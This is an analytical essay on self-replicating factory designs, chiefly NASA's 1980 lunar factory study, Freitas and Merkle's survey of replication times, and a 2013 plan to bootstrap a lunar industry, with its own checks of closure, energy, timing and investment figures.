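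The LMF's figure of 45 probably doesn't independently confirm the 40 that the team used to size its machines. In the chemistry appendix, the team chose 40 as a trial value. Earlier lunar processing designs with ratios below 2 extracted only about half a dozen elements and could not be expected to exceed 60 to 90 percent closure. Ratios above 100 seemed too high for a one-year copying time. The team then listed how much of each element the factory could get from 4,000 tons of soil.

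That list includes 400 kg of nitrogen. If a 100-ton factory contains that much, the formula gives an Rₙ of 45, the highest for any element on the list. The published figure therefore seems to come from assuming that the factory contains all the nitrogen in 4,000 tons of soil, then calculating how much soil is needed to obtain that nitrogen. The result is 4,500 tons instead of 4,000 because the second calculation allows for extraction losses and assumes the soil contains slightly less nitrogen.

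The better evidence for materials closure is the team's finding that most of the amounts on the list would be enough. The six main structural elements are so common that 4,000 tons of soil contains more than 100 tons of each. The 4 kg of boron would be enough for at least a ton of chips.

Hydrogen was the exception. The soil would supply 200 kg, and the team assigned about 39 percent of it to water, 27 percent to ammonia and most of the rest to acids and other chemicals. That left 5 percent, or 10 kg, for spills and other losses.

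This margin looks too small. The team planned to recycle the casting robot's 483 kg of water every day. If the robot lost 1 percent of that water a day, the factory would lose about 197 kg of hydrogen in a year, almost its entire supply. To stay within the 10 kg allowance, the robot could lose no more than one part in 2,000 a day, and nothing else in the factory could leak.

The team acknowledged that a major hydrogen leak could cause the factory serious problems. It suggested mining soils richer in hydrogen, processing more soil, redesigning the chemistry, taking longer to make each copy or importing a little hydrogen from Earth. Importing it seems the simplest, since even 200 kg per copy would be only 0.2 percent of the factory's mass.

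### From elements to parts

Besides obtaining enough of each element, the factory would have to turn them into machine parts. Proving that it could would have required a full parts list, which the team did not have, so it made what it called a "plausibility argument" in the parts appendix. It took a list of parts found in many ordinary machines, such as bolts, pulleys, shafts, springs, gaskets, pipes and hoses, and assumed that the lunar machines would consist mostly of the same kinds. It then argued that the factory's four manufacturing processes could make them.

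This is reasonable for bolts and shafts, but the list leaves out many of the difficult parts, including sensors, lenses, ball bearings and chips. The main acid process alone needs at least 111 automatic valves, each with several sensors to report its position and any faults. On Earth, gaskets, seals and hoses are usually rubber or plastic, and the team did not choose its four processes to make either material. The appendix also excludes electronics. The figure of about 1,000 kinds of part also rests on an assumption that the factory would contain 1,000 copies of each kind on average.

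For the cutting laser, materials closure was much easier to show than parts closure. The laser needs carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, and filling it would take only a few percent of the factory's stock of these gases. But the team wrote that it could not satisfactorily answer whether the factory could make and assemble the laser's parts. One adviser pointed out that a laser is accurate enough to finish its own mirrors, which many people considered the hardest part. A working laser also needs a power supply, cooling and electronic controls, however.

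In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) raises similar doubts about space probes, arguing that furnace linings present a chicken-and-egg problem because making one takes a hot furnace that already has a lining. This problem is less serious for the LMF because the seed would arrive with working furnaces, and the team planned to make new linings from alumina, a heat-resistant oxide of aluminum that its chemical plant would produce in quantity. A harder question is whether a lining would last long enough for the furnace to make a replacement lining as well as the linings for a copy of the factory.

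Marinko also points out that nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, which depends on the oil industry. Glass fibre and ceramics can replace it, but they are heavier and more brittle, and applying them to thin wires takes different equipment. The LMF's basalt fibre could in principle serve as insulation, and the NASA team cited a description of a machine that could wrap insulation around wires. But nobody had shown that motors and electronics wired this way would work reliably, or that the factory could build the wrapping machine.

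### Does a finite list of parts mean a small factory?

The team also took a more general argument for parts closure from von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* (1980). If somebody took apart every machine in existence, the result would be a finite number of parts, many of them identical. Making them would take fewer operations than there are parts, because one operation can often make several kinds of part. It would take even fewer machines, because one machine can often do several operations. A finite set of machines can therefore make every machine part.

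The conclusion is true but doesn't help much with the LMF, because a finite set can be enormous. The argument starts with every machine in existence, so it would still hold if the smallest self-sufficient set were as large as the world's industry. It also counts kinds of machine without measuring how much they weigh. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

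George Friedman was research director of the Space Studies Institute, which promotes industry and settlement in space. In *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication* (1996), he complains that many papers assume self-replication, on the grounds that von Neumann proved it, and go straight to the mathematics of exponential growth.

Friedman nevertheless thought that complete closure was possible on a large enough scale. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that the factories of the United States, taken together, "clearly have the ability to produce more of their own kind". Otherwise, nothing would explain where they came from. Some people have objected that these factories need human workers, who must also reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that makes all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

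That reply works for matter closure as long as people only give the instructions, but in real factories they also assemble parts, fix breakdowns and move things around. An automated factory needs machines for all of this, and it has to make those machines too. American industry is therefore good evidence that workers and machines together can make more machines, but it doesn't show that machines could do so alone.

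Freitas and Merkle also give a smaller example, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which they credit with nearly complete closure in making cars. Ford began building the 1,100-acre site in 1918. Iron ore, coal and rubber went in, and finished cars came out. But to copy itself, River Rouge would have had to make blast furnaces, presses, machine tools and a railway, not just car parts. The complex also relied on mines in several states and plantations in Brazil.

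So the size of the smallest self-sufficient factory could lie anywhere in a very wide range, with a national economy near the top. It is hard to believe that the factory would need to be as large as a national economy, which makes clothes, toys and thousands of varieties of nearly identical products that a factory doesn't need in order to copy itself. In the discussion of the online essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, one reader cites such possible simplifications to reject the claim that nothing smaller than the entire economy could reproduce itself. But this argument doesn't show how far the simplification could go, and the LMF design assumes that 100 tons would be enough.

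### Where the 90 to 96 percent figure comes from

The NASA team designed the LMF for complete closure. Discussions of the study often mention a closure of 90 to 96 percent, a figure the team cited from three earlier studies, published in 1979 and 1980, of space factories that would make products other than copies of themselves. Marinko, for example, mistakenly writes that the NASA study assumed this level and left the rest to imports.

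According to Freitas and Merkle, the earlier studies had concluded that lunar materials could supply 90 to 96 percent of the required factory mass. The team itself found that closure passes 90 percent at extraction ratios of 2 to 14, but that finding concerns only the elements in the soil. The two results measure different things, so their similar percentages do not support one another. Neither comes from a count of parts, so neither shows that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts.

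Measuring closure by mass also makes the remaining gap look small, because the missing 4 to 10 percent would consist of vitamin parts, which are light but very hard to make. Another reader of the online essay notes that these parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel.

Mass is a sensible measure of closure on the Moon, where the main purpose of closure is to save on shipping. Friedman calculated that 96 percent closure would cut the material sent from Earth by a factor of 25, since only 4 percent would still have to be shipped. Mass is less useful as a measure on Earth, where shipping is cheap and a factory that made 96 percent of its own mass could still depend on most of the world's high-technology industry.

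### Could it make its own chips?

Friedman thought the 96 percent figure left out an important factor, the weight of the equipment needed to make a product relative to the weight of the product. Making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, so if the factory needs only that much, it makes more sense to send the chips than the equipment, at least in the early stages. He thought this was why microelectronics topped everyone's list of vitamin parts.

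Freitas and Merkle accept this conclusion for factories built from ordinary-sized machines, but reject it for hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. They cite a design for a molecular arm with only about 50 parts that could, in theory, handle its own weight in atoms in about four seconds.

For comparison, they estimate how long a conventional chip-making machine would need to produce its own weight in chips. They put the machine at several tons and the chips inside it at several ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1. If the machine makes one chip a minute, they say, it will take 35,000 minutes, or 24 days, to produce its own weight.

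A three-ton chip-making machine would produce its own weight in 35,000 chips only if each chip weighed about 86 grams. A bare chip one centimetre square weighs about 0.2 grams. At one such chip a minute, the machine would need more than 28 years to produce its own weight.

Even the correct figure would be of little use for judging self-replication, because a chip-making machine consists mostly of parts other than chips. A machine that had produced three tons of chips would still have made none of the lenses, pumps, motors and frames that a second machine needs, and far more chips than that machine could use. Closure depends on whether the rest of the factory can build the equipment and supply it with sufficiently pure materials. Marinko notes that a modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialized inputs, and suggests that fitting this into a small seed "may be the entire problem".

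The LMF would not need the most advanced chips, and a plant that made simpler ones could presumably manage with fewer inputs. The team allowed 3 to 7 tons for its electronics plant. The seed would bring that plant from Earth, so the original factory might well be able to make chips from lunar silicon. But it would have to build the first copy's electronics plant on the Moon, using a casting robot, a laser and whatever other tools had come with the seed.

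## What did Freitas and Merkle's survey conclude about replication times?

The NASA team assumed its one-year copying time, so it makes sense to compare it with the times of other things that copy themselves, as Freitas and Merkle did in their 2004 survey. They concluded that large self-replicating machines would probably take months or years to make a copy, and that investors would find this too slow. The first conclusion is plausible, but the survey's data give it little support. The second assumes that the factory sells nothing while it grows.

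The survey covers von Neumann's theory, machines built from toy bricks, proposals for whole factories, viruses and hypothetical molecule-sized machines. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, counted 3,278 references and called the survey the definitive work on the subject. Freitas and Merkle classify possible designs by 137 properties, such as where a machine gets its instructions and whether it can make anything besides copies of itself.

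### A line through bacteria, trees and factories

For 126 species and nine artificial systems, Freitas and Merkle plotted the time each takes to replicate against its mass. The masses span nearly 20 powers of ten. The line they drew through the points is:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. Because replication time is proportional to the fourth root of mass, a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes ten times as long to copy itself. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, the formula gives about 53 minutes, which is realistic.

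The survey places three large designs "close to" this line. They are the LMF, an interstellar probe that Freitas designed shortly before it, and a colony of desert robots called auxons. The formula gives these times for them:

| Design | Mass used in the plot | Time on the line | Time in the design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of the interstellar probe | 443 tons | 15 years | 53.7 years | 3.7 times slower |
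| LMF | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year | 10 times faster |
| Auxons | 20 kg | 1.2 years | 0.4 years | 3 times faster |

A factor of ten looks small on a chart that covers 20 powers of ten, but for anyone planning a factory it is the difference between one year and a decade. The survey is also inconsistent about what counts as close. It describes 3D printers as about one order of magnitude below the line, but the LMF is just as far below it. Even if the LMF's working year is counted as two calendar years, it is still five times faster than the line.

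The designs don't follow the slope of the line either. The probe's seed is 4.4 times as heavy as the LMF, so it should take about 1.5 times as long to replicate, but it takes 54 times as long.

Nearly all the points on the chart represent living things, so the line mainly describes biology. At least four of the nine artificial systems, including all three in the table, existed only as proposals, and their designers assumed or estimated the replication times.

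The biological data also mix different kinds of time. In the survey's appendix, Freitas and Merkle explain that they used the time between cell divisions for bacteria, the time to first flowering for trees, and gestation time for mammals and birds, rather than age at first reproduction. A newborn mammal is much smaller than its parent and can't yet reproduce, whereas the LMF's replication time is the time to build a full-sized, working copy. For a 70 kg human, the line gives about 20 months, which is twice as long as a pregnancy but far less than the time a baby takes to grow up and have a child. Using age at first reproduction would move the mammals up the chart and would probably put the LMF even further below the line.

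Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that replication time depends on much more than mass. A machine copies itself faster if it has few parts, starts with finished components, or leaves some of the work to outside equipment. They offer living things only as a provisional benchmark until someone works out the laws for machines. If the line is accurate only to within a factor of ten, a 100-ton factory could take anywhere from one year to a century to copy itself.

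### The interstellar probe

The probe's replication time comes from Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). The design adapts Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed spacecraft that would fly past a nearby star. Freitas's version would stop at the star and land a seed on a small moon of a Jupiter-like planet. The seed would grow into a 346,000-ton factory over 500 years. The factory would then take another 500 years to build one new probe and gather its fuel, most of it from the planet's atmosphere.

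The seed weighs 443 tons. The figure of 433 tons given among the reasons for the LMF's mass seems to be a mistake, since Freitas gives 443 throughout the paper and the survey repeats that number. The complete probe weighs 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fuel.

Growing a factory first is much faster. Freitas calculated that the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe using only the machines it brought.

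The survey's figure of 53.7 years is the time the growing seed takes to double in mass. Growing from 443 to 346,000 tons in 500 years takes about 9.6 doublings, or one every 52 years. Freitas rounded the growth rate to 1.3 percent a year, which gives 53.7 years. The doubling time depends on the 500-year length of the growth stage, which Freitas assumed. The paper's growth equations give 9.6 doublings however long the stage lasts, so a 50-year stage would have given a doubling time of about five years.

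However, the machines would not have fitted into the seed on that schedule. The seed's chemical plant weighed 111 tons and would have had to weigh twice as much to do the same work in half the time, but only 34 tons of the seed were uncommitted. Freitas had already assumed that ore processing would become ten times as productive as in an existing design for a lunar aluminum plant.

The chemical plant is so large mainly because of the elements Freitas assumed the seed would contain. He gave it the same mix that American industry consumed from 1972 to 1976, with a few adjustments, such as leaving out the carbon black in car tyres. About 0.34 percent of the seed is lead, which is very rare in the material he expected the moon to be made of. According to the paper's tables, lead accounts for more than four-fifths of the ore the seed must process to copy itself. American industry used most of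 its lead in car batteries and petrol, and a space probe would need little of either. Freitas suggested that a design based on more common elements could cut the mass or the replication time by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold cut in the replication time would bring it down to about five years.

The probe needs complete closure because no supplier is within reach. Freitas supported this by comparing the 84 elements it would need with the elements likely to be available. The paper has no full list of parts. The seed's mass also excludes the 412-megawatt power supply and several repair robots that the delivery spacecraft leaves behind to help it.

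Wear is another problem for a factory that grows this slowly. Freitas allowed for spare parts equal to about 0.09 percent of the machinery's mass each year, a figure taken from Daedalus. The same paper gives 30 years as the maximum working life usually assigned to factories. If the machinery lasted 30 years, replacements would amount to 3.3 percent of the seed's mass each year, more than twice its growth rate, so the seed would shrink. Marinko notes that replication has to exceed degradation in general, and that engineers have almost no experience of machines older than about 50 years. Ordinary machines could be enough for a factory that doubles every year, but doubling every 50 years requires machines that last for centuries.

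### The auxons

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed auxons in a 1995 paper, *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*. A colony of these robots would turn desert soil, air and sunlight into solar panels and more auxons. Freitas and Merkle describe the robots as 10 to 30 centimetres long and running on electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every 10 square metres. Some scrape up soil, some carry it to ovens that extract metals and silicon, and others turn these materials into parts and assemble them.

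Bass, who interviewed both physicists for the magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, explains that they wanted cheap, simple machines that would react to their immediate surroundings. They thought the LMF's central computer was cumbersome and unnecessary. If an auxon fell off a cliff, the loss would hardly affect the colony.

The survey gives the colony's doubling time as three to six months and plots it at about four and a half. Bass gives six months and says a colony that started at the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. But doubling every six months for ten years would enlarge a football field to only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. To cover North America in that time, the colony would have to double every 3.7 months.

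The mass in the plot is a bigger problem. The 20 kg seems to be the mass of one robot, but only a whole colony of auxons can copy itself. A football field with one 20 kg robot for every 10 square metres would hold about 10 tons of robots, plus the panels, tracks and ovens. The survey's line gives 5.6 years for 10 tons, about 15 times the survey's doubling time for the auxons.

A rough estimate shows how little energy such fast doubling would allow. Suppose desert sunlight averages 250 watts per square metre over day and night, and solar cells cover all the ground and convert 10 percent of it. In four and a half months, each square metre would supply about 300 MJ. The robots alone weigh about 2 kg per square metre, so the colony would have at most 150 MJ per kilogram of robot, and less because it must also make the panels and tracks. The LMF's energy budget was about 540 MJ per kilogram. The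 auxons could need much less than that, because Lackner and Wendt planned to use only common elements, which would avoid processing large amounts of extra soil. But their doubling time is realistic only if the whole process, including making the electronics, uses very little energy.

Their evidence for closure mostly concerns chemistry. They worked out a cycle that separates the ten most common elements in desert soil, using silicon, carbon and hydrogen to strip oxygen from the metals. Those ten elements supply all the chemicals the cycle uses. Bass reports that industry had tried similar methods, and that the Reynolds Metals Company had built a pilot plant that made aluminum with carbon but cost too much.

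However, the cycle needs temperatures of up to 2,300 °C, and Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen was very likely to leak at 1,800 °C. Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never listed the elements in the robots, furnaces or chip-making plant, and did not try to show that the system could supply all its own materials. Bass nevertheless describes the system as able to copy itself without any material from outside. Lackner and Wendt were trying to show that nothing made the idea impossible, and had not designed actual robots.

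### Why might larger machines be slower?

There are physical reasons to expect larger machines to take longer to copy themselves. Moore (1956) gave one in an early proposal, *Artificial Living Plants*. He imagined solar-powered machines that would live on the seashore, extract materials such as magnesium from the water, copy themselves and swim to a factory for harvesting. The energy needed to build such a machine depends on its volume, but the sunlight it receives depends on its area. A machine twice as long, wide and tall has eight times the mass but collects only four times the sunlight, so it takes twice as long to gather the energy for a copy. Moore concluded that the machines should be small or very thin.

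The engineer J. Storrs Hall found the same relationship for the flow of materials. In summarizing his work, Freitas and Merkle consider a factory in which small machines make parts and larger ones join them into bigger parts. If the factory is twice as large in every direction, its openings have four times the area, so output rises fourfold if material moves at the same speed. The factory has eight times as much mass to reproduce, so copying again takes twice as long. In both cases, replication time is proportional to the cube root of mass.

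In living things, replication time grows with the fourth root of mass, probably because branching networks such as blood vessels distribute materials more efficiently. With a thousandfold increase in mass, replication takes ten times as long under the cube-root rule and 5.6 times as long under the fourth-root rule.

The cube-root rule compares scale models of the same machine. A factory can grow by adding more machines of the same size, so the rule does not imply that it slows down as it grows. Two LMF seeds side by side weigh twice as much as one, but each can still copy itself in the same time. The LMF also grows outward as a flat disc, so its solar canopy expands in step with its mass. Under this rule, replication time depends on the size of the individual machines and how far materials have to travel between them. The factory's total mass, which the survey plotted for the LMF, may be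 a poor guide to replication time.

Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, offers a simple model that explains replication time without using mass at all:

g = s / (n × a)

In this formula, g is the time to make one copy, s is the number of basic operations needed to build it, n is the number of working units in the machine, and a is the number of operations each unit carries out per second. If a designer replaces a single robot arm with two, the machine can work twice as fast. But if it also becomes twice as complex, a copy takes twice as many operations and g stays the same. Adding capacity speeds up copying only if capacity grows faster than complexity.

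Specialization can achieve this. A machine that makes only screws can be simpler and much faster than a general-purpose robot arm. Hall compares two hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom. The simple one is a robot arm that copies itself in about 28 hours, taking 100 billion steps at a million steps a second. The complex one has about a hundred specialized production lines and 200,000 times as many atoms, but copies itself in two thousandths of a second.

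With more cautious assumptions, Freitas and Merkle compared specialized and general-purpose systems of the same mass. They calculated that the specialized system would copy itself in one second and the general-purpose one in 40 seconds. No one has built either system, but the calculations show that mass need not determine replication speed.

The benefit depends on keeping the specialized machines busy. In a small factory, a machine that makes only screws might work for a few hours and then stand idle for the rest of the year, yet the factory would still have to copy it. A larger factory can use such machines fully, so it could copy itself faster than a small one, whereas the survey's trendline predicts that larger factories take longer.

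Hall's model also suggests that a factory should copy the same design only briefly before building a new one. If each new design is 5.8 times as complex as the last but copies itself in half the time, it is quickest to make two rounds of copies and then build the next design. With Hall's figures, the first three steps take about 100, 50 and 25 hours, and the total stays below about 200 hours however long the series is. But engineers would need to have every design ready in advance, so design work would limit the pace.

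### Would investors wait?

Freitas and Merkle conclude that only microscopic replicators would be commercially viable. They argue that nobody would pay for large ones because they would copy themselves too slowly. They guess that a typical industrial park or machine shop could copy itself in months to a year, so a millionfold expansion, which takes about 20 doublings, would take about 2 to 20 years. Venture capitalists usually want their money back in three to five years. During the expansion, the owners would also have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely, and they would end up with an ageing and possibly obsolete factory. Microscopic replicators might copy themselves in 1,000 seconds and expand a millionfold in a couple of days.

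Freitas and Merkle give the wrong time for 20 doublings of microscopic replicators. Their figure is 200,000 seconds, but at 1,000 seconds per doubling, it would be 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. The shorter time would strengthen their case if such machines existed.

The figures for large factories don't match the survey's own trendline. Completing 20 doublings in 2 to 20 years requires a doubling time of between five weeks and a year. For a 100-ton factory, the trendline gives ten years per doubling, or two centuries for all 20.

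This difference matters a great deal to an investor. Moore proposed the right test in 1956, which was to compare a machine's doubling time with the time money takes to double at compound interest. A stock of machines that doubles every ten years grows by about 7 percent a year, much like an ordinary investment. One that doubles every year grows by 100 percent a year, and Moore thought machines this fast would be very successful.

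Discounting future income therefore doesn't rule out a factory with a one-year doubling time. If investors demand a return of 20 percent a year, income they receive in 20 years is worth 1/38 as much today. If the factory has grown a millionfold by then and its machines have kept their price, the investment is still worth about 27,000 times what it cost. Prices would surely fall long before there were that many machines, but investors don't need a millionfold expansion. Ten doublings would turn a 100-ton seed into more than 100,000 tons of machinery.

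Most of the factory's machines would also be fairly new. In a stock that doubles every year, half the machines are less than a year old and three-quarters are less than two years old. They would be obsolete only if the factory kept building the original design, and the owners could update that design for each round of copies.

The factory can also sell goods while it is still expanding. Freitas and Merkle, in their map of possible designs, describe machines that can make both copies and other products as "the factory systems of the future". Suppose a factory can make its own weight in machinery or other goods each year. If it sells half its output and uses the other half to expand, it grows by 50 percent a year. A millionfold expansion then takes 34 years rather than 20, but income starts in the first year.

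The payback time depends on what the seed cost. Ignoring running costs, if the goods sell for as much per ton as the seed cost, sales cover the investment in less than two years. If they sell for a tenth as much, payback takes about six years, compared with ten for a factory that sells everything and never grows. If they sell for a thousandth as much, it takes 17 years. The survey's pessimistic conclusion is therefore most convincing for the first seed, because its cost includes all the development work. For the auxons, Bass reports an estimate of $1 billion to $100 billion, and the result would be a colony the size of a football field.

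Wages are the other serious obstacle, because if every factory needs the same number of remote operators, the wage bill grows as fast as the number of factories. In the example above, wages equal to half the value of the output would use up all the income from sales. The factory could still grow by 50 percent a year, but its owners would earn nothing until it stopped expanding. The survey's argument depends heavily on this cost, and machines that ran the factory without people would remove most of it.

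Some customers care more about finishing a large job quickly than about early income, as NASA did when it considered making solar cells on the Moon. For them, Hall's model gives the best time to switch the factory from copying itself to making products. Let S be the size of the job and s the original size of the factory, and suppose the factory can make its own size in products in one replication time. After k doublings its size is s × 2ᵏ, so the whole job takes k + S / (s × 2ᵏ) replication times. This total is smallest when the factory has grown to ln 2, or about 69 percent, of the size of the job. A 100-ton factory with a replication time of one year that had to make a million tons of goods should grow for about 13 years, and could then finish the job in a little over one more year.

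Forethought's more recent forecast, *The Industrial Explosion*, reverses the survey's order. It forecasts that AI will first direct human workers, then fully autonomous robot factories will replace their physical labour, and nanotechnology will come last. If robot factories can cover their costs while they grow, they can expand before microscopic replicators exist.

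## Can a factory start incomplete and grow into a complete one?

A factory that cannot make all its own parts can still grow, but in the long run it can grow only as fast as its suppliers allow. Suppose it makes a fraction c of its own mass, so each ton of new factory needs 1 − c tons of imports. If suppliers can deliver at most V tons a year, the factory can grow by at most V / (1 − c) tons a year, however quickly its own machines work. Once it reaches that limit, it adds the same tonnage every year instead of continuing to double.

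Ten doublings turn one 100-ton factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies weigh 102,300 tons. Building them takes 20,460 tons of imports at 80 percent closure, or 4,092 tons at 96 percent, the top of the range that earlier studies gave for lunar materials.

Suppose the factory could double every year, but rockets can land only 100 tons a year. At 96 percent closure, those imports limit growth to 2,500 tons a year. The factory doubles for five years, reaches 3,200 tons, and then grows linearly to 15,700 tons after ten years. At 80 percent closure, the limit is 500 tons a year, so the doubling ends after three years and the factory weighs 4,300 tons after ten. With complete closure, it would weigh 102,400 tons after ten years.

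Raising closure from 80 to 96 percent makes the limit five times higher, but growth is still linear. To keep doubling every year on constant deliveries, the factory would have to halve its imported share every year. If deliveries instead double every five years, the factory will eventually double every five years too. Higher closure will make it larger at any given date but won't make it double any faster.

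A 1993 study in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4* shows how quickly imports add up. It assumes that 58-ton manufacturing facilities double in number every three months and that each copy needs 10 percent of its mass from Earth. On those assumptions, making 1,023 copies would take two and a half years and about 5,900 tons of imports. The study checks that the equipment from one cargo flight will last until the next arrives, but it simply assumes the three-month doubling time.

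### A factory that becomes more complete as it grows

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed a way around this limit. A small, incomplete set of modern machines would be sent to the Moon and used to make a larger set of crude ones. The crude machines would make better ones, and each generation would import a smaller share of its parts until the industry needed nothing from Earth.

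They call growing an incomplete factory into a complete one "bootstrapping", and compare it to building the machines of the 1700s and then working forward to the present within a few decades. They expect this to go faster than the original industrial development because the inventions already exist and Earth can supply whatever is missing in the meantime.

Their lunar industry could also be spread across the Moon, with a single laboratory making chips for every site. This partly answers Friedman's objection that chip-making equipment weighs far more than the chips a factory needs, since one laboratory could serve thousands of tons of industry and would not have to be duplicated in every 100-ton copy.

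The first shipment weighs 7.7 tons. It contains five excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots for assembly and a 2-ton power unit. Together these turn 20 kg of soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. This extraction ratio of 5 is much lower than the LMF's 40, probably because the first machines use crude alloys of common metals. The plan also uses ice near the lunar poles, which nobody could count on in 1980. The ice contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, so the industry could make plastics and rubber, and it would not depend on the 200 kg of hydrogen that the LMF had to extract from dry soil.

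The plan has these generations:

| Generation | Mass of machines, relative to Earth-built ones | Share of electronics made on the Moon | What it can newly make or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | None | Crude alloys, ceramics, gases, solar cells |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | None | The same materials in larger amounts |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | A few crude components | Plastics and rubber |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 90% | Circuit boards, with imported chips |
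| 4.0 | 1 | 95% | Lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips |
| 5.0 | 1 | 99% | Chips and complete robots |
| 6.0 | 1 | 100% | Everything it needs |

Each generation runs for two years and is then taken out of service, except for the solar cells and robots. At first, operators on Earth control the robots through a simulation to compensate for the 2.5-second radio delay. By the last generation, the robots need almost no supervision.

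The percentages in the table apply only to electronics, which make up about 5 percent of the first set's mass. If later sets are similar, a generation that makes 90 percent of its electronics imports only about 0.5 percent of its mass, not counting the motors and cameras for its robots. But an industry of 40,000 tons would contain about 2,000 tons of electronics, so the team concluded that the industry would have to make its own chips on the Moon within a few decades.

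### The fast case and the slow case

The team calculated the growth in a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time from one generation to the next. In the fast case, each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour whenever it has power, which could be 70 percent of the time near the lunar poles. Rockets land 41 tons of equipment in total, and by the end the industry has 40,000 tons of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots.

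In the slow case, the printers pause half the time, so they average 0.25 kg an hour while power is available. The pauses leave time for experiments and let the robots catch up with assembly. Rockets land only 12 tons, and the industry ends up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots.

Halving the production rate therefore makes the final industry about 256 times smaller. Six halvings, one for each step in the table, account for a factor of 64. The remaining factor of about 4 probably comes from jobs that do not shrink with the industry. For example, Generation 3.0 has to make 80 tons of construction equipment for the dust-free buildings used in chip production, which takes a much larger share of a small industry's output than of a large one's.

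If Generation 2.5 takes a separate two years, the six steps take 12 years in total. The estimate in the paper's abstract is about 20 years for the 12-ton case. Elsewhere the team says the slow case runs eight years behind the fast one. That would account for the difference, but they do not explain the eight-year figure.

Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tons in 12 years takes about 12.3 doublings, or roughly one a year. The slow case has 4.3 doublings in 12 to 20 years, so each takes between three and five years.

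Metzger and colleagues calculate that the industry would use more energy than the United States 11 years after the fifth generation, and about a million times as much 12 years after that. They assume that energy use triples every year, so it doubles in under eight months. If it doubled once a year, the industry would take about 17 years to overtake the United States.

### Which numbers decide the outcome?

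Printing speed matters most. The time a set of machines needs to produce its own weight is its mass divided by its output. The first, crude set weighs 7.7 tons and makes 4 kg of parts an hour for 70 percent of the time, so it produces its own weight in just under four months. A next-generation set is 2.5 times as heavy, so a crude set needs a little over nine months to make one.

But the team acknowledges that 0.5 kg an hour was a high estimate. Commercial printers of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At 0.1 kg an hour, the same calculation gives about 19 months for a modern set and almost four years for a crude one. The team found that a generation might then have to work for as long as ten years, during which machines would break down and the operators' wages would add up. They suggested printing moulds and casting the parts in aluminum or iron, which they thought should easily reach 1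 kg an hour.

More printers help only up to a point, because each printer adds to the mass that the set has to reproduce. The team gives the example of a 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70 percent of the time. They say it would produce its own weight in about three months and a crude copy in 7.5 months. At that speed, it would need about six months and 15 months, twice as long as stated. The published times fit a speed of 0.2 kg an hour.

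The baseline speed is also inconsistent. It is 0.5 kg an hour in the main results but 0.4 in a later passage, which gives a maximum production of about 6 tons per generation. One printer working for two years makes 6.1 tons at 0.5 kg an hour and 4.9 tons at 0.4, so 0.5 is probably the intended figure.

Sunlight also has a large effect. Away from the poles, the industry could operate only about 40 percent of the time. In the team's runs, cutting the operating time from 70 to 40 percent shrank the final industry to less than a tenth of the size.

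The speed of the robots mainly affects how much must be launched from Earth. The team assumed that one robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine at first and eight weeks by the end, as the machines become more sophisticated. The launch mass falls to about 12 tons if the robots are three times as fast and rises to about 83 tons if they are three times as slow, because the early generations then have to import more robots. Adding six to eight years to the schedule would avoid that increase. Even in the baseline, assembly takes a lot of labour. At 150 kg each, 100,000 robots would weigh 15,000 tons, more than a third of the mass of the whole industry.

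Some of the inputs were based on evidence. The team and its collaborators had tested chemical plants for lunar soil on Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010, and had field-tested excavators. The solar-cell machine came from earlier engineering studies. The assembly times, the extra mass of crude machines and the electronics percentages were judgements.

The power figures look optimistic. The first set uses 64 kilowatts to make 4 kg of parts an hour, which is 58 MJ per kilogram, about a ninth of the LMF's energy budget per kilogram. Its refinery uses about 11 MJ of electricity for each kilogram of metal, while smelting aluminum on Earth takes about 50. But mirrors would also supply some heat, and a mostly iron alloy would need less energy than aluminum. The model also produces far more solar power than it uses, so higher energy needs might not slow its growth much.

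The electronics percentages are a more serious weakness because the whole plan depends on them. They are targets, and the spreadsheet does not test whether the industry could meet them. The team scaled the later generations up from the first set, which contains no equipment for making electronics. They argued that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But building them on Earth takes parts and materials from a vast network of suppliers, and the lunar industry would have had only about a decade to create a substitute. The team said that if the industry missed the targets, it could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable, but that would bring back the linear limit.

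The model shows that the mass landed from Earth need not be large if closure rises quickly enough, but it cannot establish that closure would rise that quickly. It also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and paying their operators.

### Where did the 80 percent figure come from?

The slow case stays near 100 tons for several generations, and the team thought it might be significant that NASA's seed had the same mass. They took this as agreement that 100 tons was about the right size for a nearly complete industry. The match is weak evidence, because the 1980 NASA team had picked that mass partly for convenience. The later team also wrote, incorrectly, that the NASA study had not attempted full closure.

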